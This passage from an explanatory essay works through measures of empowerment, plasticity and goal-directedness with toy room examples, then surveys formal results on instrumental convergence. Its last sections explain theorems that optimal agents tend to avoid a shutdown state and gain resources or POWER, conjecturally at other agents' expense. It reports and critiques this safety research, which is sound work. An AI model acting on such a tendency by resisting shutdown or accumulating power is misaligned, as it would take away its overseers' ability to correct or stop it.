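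This can mislead the agent when it compares states. If it has practised in the slippery hub but has never visited the ordinary hub, it may estimate 0.643 bits for the first and 0 bits for the second, although the true values are 0.643 and 2. It will then choose the slippery hub, where it has less control, and will not collect the experience that would correct its mistake. An exact calculation with a poor model can lead to a similar mistake, but here the error always makes unfamiliar places look worse.

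The choice of source can make matters worse. Suppose the decoder has learned to recognise the results of buttons 1 and 2 in the hub, but still guesses at random among all four buttons when it sees end room 3 or 4. If the agent presses all the buttons equally often, the bound is 1 bit. Mohamed and Rezende's formula for the best source then makes the agent press buttons 1 and 2 more often, at 40% each, and buttons 3 and 4 only 10% each. The bound rises to 1.32 bits, while the actual mutual information falls from 2 bits to 1.72. The agent also gets less practice with the buttons it most needs to learn about. More training may fix this in a world with four buttons, but in skill discovery an agent can end up practising only a few skills. To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues kept all skills equally likely.

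With continuous actions, maximising the bound may have no sensible answer, because the agent can keep increasing the spread of its actions without limit. Mohamed and Rezende prevent this by restricting the entropy of the source, which introduces a setting β that controls how much variety counts. The scores then no longer have their usual meaning in bits. With β = 2 and a perfect decoder, the hub scores 1 instead of 2. The network trained in step 4 adds its own error, which can go in either direction, so the final number may not be a lower bound.

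### A test with rare rewards

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested whether something like empowerment helps an agent find a reward it rarely encounters. They followed up a suggestion by Salge and colleagues that an agent might have to explore because it must model its world accurately to control it.

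Their agents lived in three small grid worlds and could see only the seven-by-seven area around or in front of them. In one world the agent had to walk through three rooms to reach a goal. In another it had to find a key and open a locked door, and in the third it had to pass through two doors, one of them locked, to pick up a ball. In each world the agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that.

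A baseline agent used only this reward. A "curious" agent received extra reward when a neural network compressed its observations poorly, which is a sign of novelty. The empowerment-inspired agent had two networks that predicted its next observation, one of which also received its latest action as input. Its extra reward was the difference between their errors, so the reward was larger when the action helped predict the next observation. Massari and colleagues trained each agent ten times in each world.

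| World | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The numbers are the average time steps each agent needed to master the task, counting a failed run as 10 million. The empowerment-inspired agent learned about ten times as fast as the baseline in the three rooms, but the curious agent was even faster. The agents did not differ significantly in the world with the locked door. The empowerment-inspired agent did best in the corridor, but its advantage over the baseline was small and only just statistically significant.

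The extra reward approximated the mutual information between the agent's actual actions and their results, rather than empowerment, and linking even that to the prediction errors required three assumptions. An agent that always presses the same button in the hub keeps its empowerment but would earn nothing from a reward for mutual information. Such a reward therefore encourages the agent to explore by varying its actions, which could explain the faster learning without any preference for highly empowered states.

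Massari and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they tuned the networks by hand for each world. The experiment is evidence that rewarding an agent for having observable effects can help it explore, but Salge and colleagues' suggestion about empowerment itself remains open.

### What happens in groups

When several agents share a world, each one's actions interfere with what the others can control. In a 2007 simulation by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, agents on a grid could sense only how many others were in each direction. An agent needed others around to have anything to sense, but could not move in a crowd. When the agents were evolved to maximise their own empowerment, they formed various structures that balanced having others to sense with having room to move.

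Shah and colleagues have extended the linear-Gaussian method to several agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that makes its own effects harder to detect, and divides its budget by water-filling. This changes the noise for the other agents, so they divide their budgets again. They repeat this until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own distribution. Each agent then acts to increase its own empowerment.

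In the smallest case, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the torque on its own pendulum and maximized its empowerment over that pendulum's angle, looking 1.3 seconds ahead. When one motor was much stronger, that agent usually held its pendulum upright and the tendon kept the weaker one down. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have had.

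Shah and colleagues describe these outcomes as dominance and cooperation. Neither agent intended to dominate or help the other, because neither assigned any value to what the other could do. The simulation shows that the same selfish motive can lead to either result, depending largely on the agents' relative strength. The outcome changes when Shah and colleagues make one agent maximise the other's empowerment.

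The researchers then simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without further control, nearly all of them ended up heading the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When the agents could also steer to maximise their empowerment over their heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

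A plausible explanation is instability, which also makes an upright pendulum attractive to an agent. Neighbours heading the same way as the agent quickly correct any small turn it makes, so it has little lasting influence on its heading. If they are heading the opposite way, a small turn can decide which way they pull it round.

Charlesworth and Turner (2019) got almost the opposite result with a related measure. Their simulated agents maximised the number of different views they could have in the future, and formed cohesive flocks that moved in the same direction. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to what the agents observe. Two motives that both amount to "keep your options open" can therefore produce a united flock or a divided one, so it is hard to test either motive against real birds without first knowing what the birds are trying to control.

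### Do people seek empowerment?

Evidence from people bears more directly on the behavioural hypothesis. Salge and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a manual control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. This fits the idea that people like being in control, but a task that responds poorly to someone's actions is also harder, and the difficulty alone could frustrate them.

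Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game*, studied what people choose when nobody gives them a specific target, using data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements, such as water and fire, and combine them to create up to 720 objects, which they can combine in turn. Some objects lead to many others, while some lead to none.

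The researchers compared several possible motives. A player might choose combinations that seem likely to work, or try elements they have not used much. An empowerment-seeking player would favour objects that open up many further combinations. The players' choices reflected a wish for the next attempt to succeed, but they also favoured objects that would let them create more.

This preference disappeared in a version of the game where the objects had no recognisable meanings. Players of the normal game can guess that water will be more useful than some obscure object because they know what water does in the real world. Players without such knowledge could not tell which objects would open up more options. This supports Salge and colleagues' point that an agent needs a model of its world before it can seek empowerment, and suggests that people already have much of that model when they start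 playing.

The game is weaker evidence that people value options for their own sake. The point of Little Alchemy 2 is to make new objects, so a player who only wanted a large collection would also choose objects that lead to many others. Brändle and colleagues also measured empowerment by what an object could go on to create, not by calculating a channel capacity. The two measures are closely related in this game because each combination always gives the same result, but the study cannot show whether people would still prefer many possible outcomes if they couldn't control which one they got.

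## Does a high score mean that something is an agent?

Suppose two people play in the hub. One presses buttons at random. The other knows where every button leads, wants to be in end room 3 and always presses button 3. Both have an empowerment of 2 bits, because the score doesn't depend on which buttons they actually press.

"Agency" can mean that someone has influence available, that they use it, or that they use it for a goal. Empowerment measures only available influence. A score of 2 bits is evidence that a player's choice of button would affect what happens, but not that the player uses that influence or has a goal.

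The obvious way to measure exercised influence is to drop the maximum from the definition of empowerment and calculate the mutual information for the actions a player actually takes. This gives the random player 2 bits and the expert 0, because the expert always ends up in the same room and there is no variation for their actions to explain. The random player therefore scores higher, although most people would say that the expert makes better use of the hub. Pressing a different button would have taken the expert to a different room, but that is a fact about the buttons, and empowerment already counts it.

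A low score is not evidence against agency either. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, but the expert's score also falls to 0 if they move to the closed cell. They are still alive there, still want to be in end room 3 and may be planning what to do if someone lets them out.

### Where does the agent end and the world begin?

Suppose the expert can't reach the hub's buttons and has to use a motorised arm, which presses the button they ask for 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the agent is the person alone, the arm is part of the world, and the person's empowerment is 0.643 bits, as in the slippery hub. If the agent is the person and the arm together, its actions are the arm's presses, and its empowerment is 2 bits. The room is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the observer counts as part of the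 agent.

A person who wrongly believed that the arm was reliable would also estimate their own empowerment at 2 bits.

The formula doesn't require anything that people would recognise as an agent. If a weather vane has eight positions and always follows the wind, an observer could treat the wind's direction as an action and the vane's position as an observation. The channel capacity would then be 3 bits, which is more than anyone in the hub has. The choice of sensors matters just as much, since a display of the last button pressed was enough to give the closed cell 2 bits.

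### Being influenced as well as having influence

The wind is an unconvincing agent partly because the vane has no effect on it. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues start from the idea that an agent must be open to influence from what it observes, as well as able to influence it. They call this openness plasticity, and define it with the same directed information as closed-loop empowerment but in the opposite direction. If the agent acts first, its plasticity in a particular environment over *n* steps is

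$$I(O\to A)=\sum_{t=2}^{n} I(O_1,\dots,O_{t-1};\,A_t\mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits that earlier observations provide about the next action, beyond what earlier actions provide. An agent that follows a fixed list of actions has zero plasticity, and so does one that ignores its observations and chooses at random. The full definition takes the largest value over a set of possible environments. It also allows separate time windows for observations and actions, so it could measure how much this morning's observations affect this afternoon's actions.

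Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In their framework, the agent and the environment are both rules that turn the history so far into the next symbol, and only the labels "action" and "observation" distinguish them. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence on him is both her empowerment and his plasticity. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, which raises that player's empowerment and the opponent's potential plasticity.

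Their main theorem says that exercised empowerment and plasticity compete. It relies on a conservation law that James Massey and Peter Massey had proved in 2005 and that Abel and colleagues generalise:

$$I(A;O)=I(A\to O)+I(O\to A)$$

The left-hand side is all the information that the agent's actions and observations share. It cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. If the agent has *k* possible actions and *m* possible observations at each step, then over *n* steps

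$$I(A\to O)+I(O\to A)\le n\log_2 \min(k,m)$$

(The published bound counts one step too few. For a single step it would be zero, although the random player in the hub has 2 bits of exercised empowerment.)

The lobby that leads at random to one of four copies of the hub shows the trade-off. The first press makes no difference, and the second press can carry at most 2 bits. A player who presses at random has 2 bits of exercised empowerment and no plasticity. An expert who looks at the copy and presses whichever button leads to end room 3 has 2 bits of plasticity and no exercised empowerment. A player could also use the copy to choose a pair of buttons, either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, then toss a coin to choose within the pair, which gives 1 bit of each.

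The expert reaches the same room every time because they respond to what they see. Their exercised empowerment is zero because, as in the hub, anyone who knows what they have seen can predict what they will do. Their available empowerment is still 2 bits, so the theorem does not mean that an agent loses control by paying attention.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever has more effect in each room to the right, and in the last room the mouse fully controls the light. The mouse can learn the most from the light in the leftmost room and has the most influence over it in the rightmost. The example only shows what each room makes possible, though, because a mouse that ignored the light would have no plasticity in any room.

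Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and its plasticity are both above zero. When applied to a single agent in a single world, this test is too strict. It excludes the expert in the lobby, whose exercised empowerment is zero. It also excludes everyone in a deterministic world, where plasticity is always zero because no observation could have been different. They discuss the deterministic case, and suggest considering a range of possible environments or measuring how observations affect an agent's memory instead of its actions. But if the test uses what an agent could do across many possible situations, it becomes so easy that a thermostat passes, since the temperature affects its switch and its switch affects the temperature.

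High plasticity isn't necessarily useful either. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) calculated what an agent would do if it maximised only a step-by-step version of plasticity. In one world, the agent could cross a bridge to either a room where it moved predictably or one where every action sent it somewhere random. It headed for the random room, because an agent can only respond to events that vary. In a smaller world with two states and two actions, the best policy ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no exercised empowerment. Exercised empowerment is always zero under a deterministic policy like this one, so the result doesn't mean that the agent had lost its options. Lucas and Precup describe their work as preliminary.

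### Counting only the actions an agent can afford

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) also uses channel capacity but limits which action sequences count. Each action has a cost, and the agent has a budget. "Feasible empowerment" is the channel capacity over only the action sequences whose total cost is within the agent's starting budget. If buttons 1 and 2 in the hub cost one coin each and buttons 3 and 4 cost three each, a player with two coins has 1 bit of feasible empowerment and a player with three coins has 2 bits. The rule is only an approximation when the agent can earn more along the way, because it checks the budget only at the start.

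Tsiokos also separates agency, the ability to make a difference, from "agenthood", which is being a lasting thing that has actions at all. Feasible empowerment measures agency. His test for agenthood includes a "viability kernel", the set of safe states from which the agent always has the resources for some action that is certain to keep it in the set. He also checks whether a coarse description of the agent stays stable while finer details change. This excludes some things that have influence only for a moment.

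His simulated agent moves around a ring, can suffer damage and can use resources to make repairs. In the standard version, the viability kernel has 64 states and the median feasible empowerment over two steps is 1.66 bits. Without repair, no state is viable and empowerment is 0 by convention. When the effect of a move depends on its timing, so that moving left then right can have a different result from moving right then left, two-step empowerment is 1.66 bits. When timing makes no difference, it is 1.12 bits. One-step empowerment is 1.05 bits in both cases.

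The paper also includes two null controls, which are cases where the correct answer is known to be zero. In one, the system changes over time but has only one possible action, and its empowerment is 0 bits at every horizon tested. This result follows from the definition, so the control tests the program more than the theory.

In the other, more useful control, an outside schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. If a researcher mistakenly treats the schedule as the agent's action instead of as part of the world, the calculation gives 1 bit when it should give 0. Treating the random draw in the roulette room as the player's choice would be the same mistake, and would raise the score from 0 to 2 bits.

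But the formula gives a valid answer for either model. Identifying the mistake requires knowing that the agent cannot set the schedule, and Tsiokos assumes the boundary and the available actions instead of discovering them. He also states that empowerment is not a theory of goals. An agent may have high empowerment but no aim, or pursue a goal relentlessly with very few options.

### Randomness given what the agent has seen

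A measure of goal-directedness has to examine what the agent actually does. One ingredient is causally conditioned entropy, which the computer scientist Brian Ziebart and colleagues used in 2010 to infer goals from behaviour. It is the randomness of an agent's actions given only what it has seen so far:

$$H(A\,\|\,O)=-\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi(a_t\mid \text{what the agent has seen before acting at } t)\right]$$

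It describes the agent's choices, whereas causal path entropy describes the future paths of a whole system. In the lobby, someone who saw only a list of the expert's second presses would think them random, with an entropy of 2 bits. If they also knew which copy the expert saw each time, the entropy would be 0, but for the random player it would still be 2 bits. An observer could work out the random player's button from the copy and the end room, but the end room doesn't count because the player hadn't seen it when pressing the button.

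Ziebart's method uses this entropy to avoid assuming too much about an agent. Suppose an observer knows only that 70% of the time, a player in the hub reaches end room 3. The observer has no evidence about which buttons the player presses the rest of the time. The most random policy that fits the evidence gives button 3 a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three buttons a probability of 0.1.

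### Does assuming a goal make behaviour easier to predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine this method with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps:

1. Propose a goal by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be.
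2. For every average utility that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Calculate how much better its predictions are than uniform guesses.

In symbols, for a system with policy π and *k* actions available at each step,

$$G_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log_2\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log_2\tfrac1k\right)\right]$$

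where π′ ranges over the policies from step 2. These include incompetent policies as well as perfect ones, so a system can be goal-directed without being good at reaching its goal.

MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.722 bits. Random guessing scores −1 bit, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.278 bits. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and so would one that always ran away, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to treat avoidance differently. They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69 instead of 0.278 and 1.

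For the goal of reaching end room 3, the random player in the hub scores 0 and the expert scores 2 bits. The expert also scores 2 bits in the slippery hub, where button 3 is still the best choice even though it fails 30% of the time. Empowerment there is only 0.643 bits, so a weak agent can be as goal-directed as a powerful one. In the roulette room the expert scores 0 however consistently they press button 3, because every policy does equally well there and step 2 leaves only random pressing. MacDermott and colleagues prove in general that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

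If nobody knows a system's goal, its score is the highest it gets for any goal in a chosen set. In the hub, a broken machine that can press only button 3 therefore scores 2 bits, the same as the expert, because assuming that its goal is end room 3 predicts its behaviour perfectly. Testing both in varied circumstances helps to tell them apart. In the lobby, the broken machine ends up in all four end rooms equally often, so assuming a preference among them doesn't help to predict its behaviour, and its score is 0.

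### Tests and limits

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where wind sometimes blew the agent towards a cliff. They took a successful policy and replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. The score for the best-fitting goal they could find fell from 26.1 with 10% randomness to about 0.1 with 90%. With 10% randomness, the score for the reward the policy was designed to obtain was only 2.4, so the result depends heavily on which goals a researcher considers.

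Another test made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to four. The score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. The score for the best-fitting goal hardly changed, because the agent still headed for the nearest target squares and its behaviour looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal.

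The choice of outcomes can also make the measure meaningless. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, since an observer can always say that it wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system may also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something the researcher did not think to measure. They say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean that a system has no goals.

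The score also applies only to the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. An assumed goal may also predict behaviour only because it happens to coincide with the real one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and checking whether the prediction still holds, though they leave this to later work. Their method requires running different policies in the environment, so it cannot work from recordings alone, and it may take too much computation for large systems.

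Even a correct high score may not identify the system's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. For example, if a person reliably collects money, an observer may not be able to tell whether the person wants the money itself or something it will buy.

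### Four players in the lobby

The measures are easiest to compare for players who differ only in how they choose their second press. As before, each copy of the hub shifts the wiring by one, so button 1 leads to end room 1 in the first copy, end room 2 in the second, and so on. One player presses at random, a broken machine always presses button 3, a copycat presses the button with the same number as the copy, and the expert presses whichever button leads to end room 3.

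| Player | Available empowerment | Exercised empowerment | Plasticity | Goal-directedness towards end rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken machine | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copycat | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Expert | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All values are in bits. The copycat's 1 bit is an accident. Copying the number leads only to end rooms 1 and 3, so a preference for those two rooms predicts its choices fairly well.

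A high empowerment score is evidence that an agent could influence what happens, and high feasible empowerment is evidence of the narrower claim that it has the resources to do so. High exercised empowerment shows that the results change when the agent's actions change, but the random player scores highest on it. High plasticity shows that a player responds to what they see, whatever the reason. Only the goal-directedness score separates the expert from all the other players, and it would stay the same if the room became slippery and the expert lost most of their power.

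## What has been proved about instrumental convergence?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to formalize the part about resources. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. Suppose nothing in one region affects the agent's utility, but the agent could carry out a "cheap lunch" there, meaning a series of actions that yields new resources and returns whatever it used. Making solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If a plan leaves the region's resources alone and has enough to spare for the cheap lunch, adding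 the cheap lunch never lowers the plan's utility. If the new resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere, the best plan will take them, so an agent's indifference to a region does not protect what is in it. The proof is short because extra resources can never leave the agent worse off in this model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

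### POWER as average success

Turner and colleagues assume less. They use a decision process with finitely many states and actions, and no separate category of resources. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and treat each reward function as a goal. A state's power is then, roughly, how well an optimal agent starting there would do on average over many reward functions.

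For a reward function *R*, the optimal value *V*\**_R*(*s*, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from state *s*. Averaging this over a distribution of reward functions gives the average optimal value. Turner and colleagues correct it in three ways to get their measure, which they write in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

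Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control because it is already there. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step. Without this, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. Dividing by γ compensates for the one-step delay before the first remaining reward, which is discounted by a factor of γ. With these corrections, an agent that will receive a reward of 1 at every future step has a POWER of 1, whatever the discount factor.

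To calculate POWER for the four rooms, suppose each room's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the closed cell, the agent gets that cell's reward, which averages 1/2. From the hub, it can go to whichever of the four end rooms has the highest reward. Four random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into five pieces of equal average length, so the highest of the four rewards averages 4/5.

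In the slippery hub the agent presses the button for the best end room. It gets 0.7 of that room's reward and 0.1 of each of the others on average, which is the same as 0.6 of the best reward plus 0.1 of the sum of all four:

$$0.6\times 0.8+0.1\times(4\times 0.5)=0.68$$

| Starting room | What an optimal agent earns per step | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cell | The cell's own reward | 0.5 |
| Hub | The highest of four rewards | 0.8 |
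| Slippery hub | 0.6 of the highest, plus 0.1 of the sum of all four | 0.68 |
| Roulette room | The average of four rewards | 0.5 |

The discount factor makes no difference here, because the first press settles everything. The lowest score is 0.5 instead of 0, because even an agent with no control receives an average reward. (The rooms come out in the same order as they did for empowerment.)

One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have higher POWER on average. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move between two states with certainty in one step in either direction, the states differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent gains or loses much POWER only through steps that it can't quickly undo.

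### Matching one reward function with another

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the closed cell has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the cell has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. To say that the hub generally offers more without picking a distribution that favours it, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements.

Suppose a foyer has one door to the closed cell and another to the version of the hub that has a "wait" button. Each reward function that makes the cell strictly better then has its own partner that makes the hub strictly better, which we get by swapping the rewards of the cell and the hub. After the swap, the agent can wait in the hub forever and get exactly what it used to get in the cell. The cell now gives what the hub used to give, which must be less, because otherwise waiting in the hub would have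 been at least as good as the cell before the swap. The hub is therefore strictly better now. No two reward functions share a partner, because the swap never turns different reward functions into the same one.

The general argument has the same form. Suppose swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future available through a smaller option into one available through a larger option. The larger option's futures then contain a copy of the smaller one's, and each reward function that favours the smaller option has a partner that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues prove this both when options are compared by POWER and when they are compared by optimality, under slightly different conditions.

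"Most" has an exact and fairly weak meaning in these theorems. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all the reward functions that assign the same rewards to the states in some order. In every orbit, the following must hold:

$$\#\{R' \text{ that strictly favour the hub}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R' \text{ that strictly favour the cell}\}$$

Ties count for neither side, and the two numbers may be equal. When the hub also offers a future that could be uniquely best and has no counterpart in the cell, as it does here, the hub must win outright in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in all of them. (Turner and colleagues state the definition for distributions of reward functions, of which a single reward function is a special case.)

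The count gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues accept that designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others, since they are usually trying to write a good one. Even if most rearrangements of a reward function favour the hub, the original may not, since an agent whose goal is to be in the cell will go there.

### From average reward to avoiding shutdown

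The result for the foyer holds at every discount rate, but its condition is hard to satisfy because the two sets of futures must match step by step. Without the "wait" button, the match fails because every future through the hub then includes one step in the hub, while an agent that chooses the cell stays there from the first step.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward is 1 in the hub, 0.9 in the cell and 0 in the end rooms. The cell is better because the agent could collect the hub's reward only once. Swapping the rewards of the hub and the cell increases the cell's advantage.

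Turner and colleagues' other main result needs a much weaker condition, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the case γ = 1. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so the rooms it passes through on the way don't matter. The closed cell allows one such long-run outcome and the hub allows four. Swapping the cell's reward with that of any end room turns a reward function that favours the cell into one that favours the hub, so optimal policies tend to choose the hub with or without the "wait" button. For example, if one of the seven rooms (counting the foyer) gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, four of the seven possible placements favour the hub, one favours the cell and two are ties.

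The argument about shutdown applies this result. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Suppose there is at least one other state where the agent could stay for good. Whenever a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the rewards of those two states makes the other state best. So in every orbit, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is optimal at least as often as ending up there. Since the agent can't leave shutdown, a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it.

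That last step applies only to terminal states. For the same reason, an optimal robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a particular room, but it may still walk through the centre.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the argument with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is immediately to the player's left, moving left leads to a single "game over" state, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Optimal policies therefore tend not to move left, even though most of the reward functions considered have nothing to do with the game's score.

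This result covers only γ = 1, and it has been only partly extended to patient agents with γ just below 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding step for optimal actions to later work. Their broader idea, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, is a conjecture.

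The count also depends on treating shutdown as a single state. A designer could use a separate terminal state for each condition the world might be in at shutdown, and an agent that cared about those conditions could then reach many outcomes through shutdown.

Finally, chance can break the match between two sets of outcomes. Suppose the foyer's other door leads to the slippery hub, and every room gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives 0. If the cell is the bad room, the slippery hub is better. If one of the end rooms is bad, the agent earns an average of at most 0.9 per step through the slippery hub and a certain 1 in the cell. The cell is therefore better in four of the five arrangements. With independent uniform rewards, the slippery hub would be the better choice 68% of the time, but "most" requires the count to favour the slippery hub in every orbit. Turner and colleagues warn that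 irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to meet, and nearly all real choices involve some.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a small example, for which Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, suggested an everyday version. A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school and then either enter a third career or still go to college.

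Trade school leaves all three careers available, while college leaves two. If only the careers carry rewards, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfectly patient agent has a POWER of 3/4 at trade school and 2/3 at college. But each career is equally likely to be the best, and an agent headed for either of the two that begin at college would waste time by going to trade school first. Going to trade school is therefore optimal with probability only 1/3, and going straight to college with probability 2/3.

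| First choice | Careers still available | POWER | Chance of being optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two columns differ because POWER averages how much the agent can get, while an action is optimal if it is better than the alternatives by any margin. Going to trade school leads to a better career in a third of cases. In the rest, it causes a short delay, which makes college the better choice but doesn't affect a perfectly patient agent's POWER.

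Turner interpreted an early version of his theorem as showing that agents seek out powerful states, until Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that the college example "kills any hope" of proving that an agent heads for the future states with the most power. The agent's best destination depends on where it starts, and a powerful state may be too far out of the way.

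Sometimes two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. For an agent that maximises average reward, the action leading to the larger set then does tend to be both POWER-seeking and optimal. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be fairly common wherever actions are irreversible.

### Agents that are not optimal

Optimal policies are a strange standard for judging what a real agent can do. Any given person would buy the winning lottery ticket under some policy, but that person doesn't have the power to win the lottery, because they don't know which ticket will win. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

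In their example, an agent could reach five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Once it has discovered the three easy states, its POWER is 3/4, and if it also found the other two, its POWER would be 5/6. An agent can therefore gain this kind of power by learning, without moving to a different state.

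Turner later became much more critical of the original theory. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his essay on the results, calling the theory correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He wrote that the essay gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that his follow-up work treated them more realistically.

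That work is by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They replace the optimal agent with any procedure that takes some parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let *A* be a small set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if there are *n* ways of rearranging the parameter that meet three conditions:

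- whenever the parameter makes *A* more likely than *B*, each rearrangement makes *B* more likely than *A*;
- each rearranged parameter is one that the procedure is allowed to receive;
- no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Each parameter that favours *A* then has *n* partners of its own that favour *B*. In every orbit, at least *n* times as many parameters favour *B* as favour *A*. If *B* contains 500 copies of *A*, the ratio is at least 500 to 1. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many parameters favour *B* as favour *A*. Turner (2022) summarises the change in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* by saying that a larger share of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as more power is at stake.

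Turner and Tadepalli's main example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to the ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. The results depend on how the agent chooses. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with that outcome's utility. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, which here means a utility of at least 3.

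| How the agent chooses | Assignments that favour survival | Ties | Assignments that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the agent that always chooses the ghost lacks the tendency, because changing its utilities never changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided the larger set of outcomes contains copies of the smaller one.

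The list includes an agent that picks outcomes at random and one that tries to do as badly as possible, so the theorem does not depend on anything like a desire for power, or even on competence at pursuing a goal. Survival is favored because two of the three outcomes require it. This makes the result very general, but its conclusion depends on what counts as an outcome and whether the agent's choices actually range over those outcomes.

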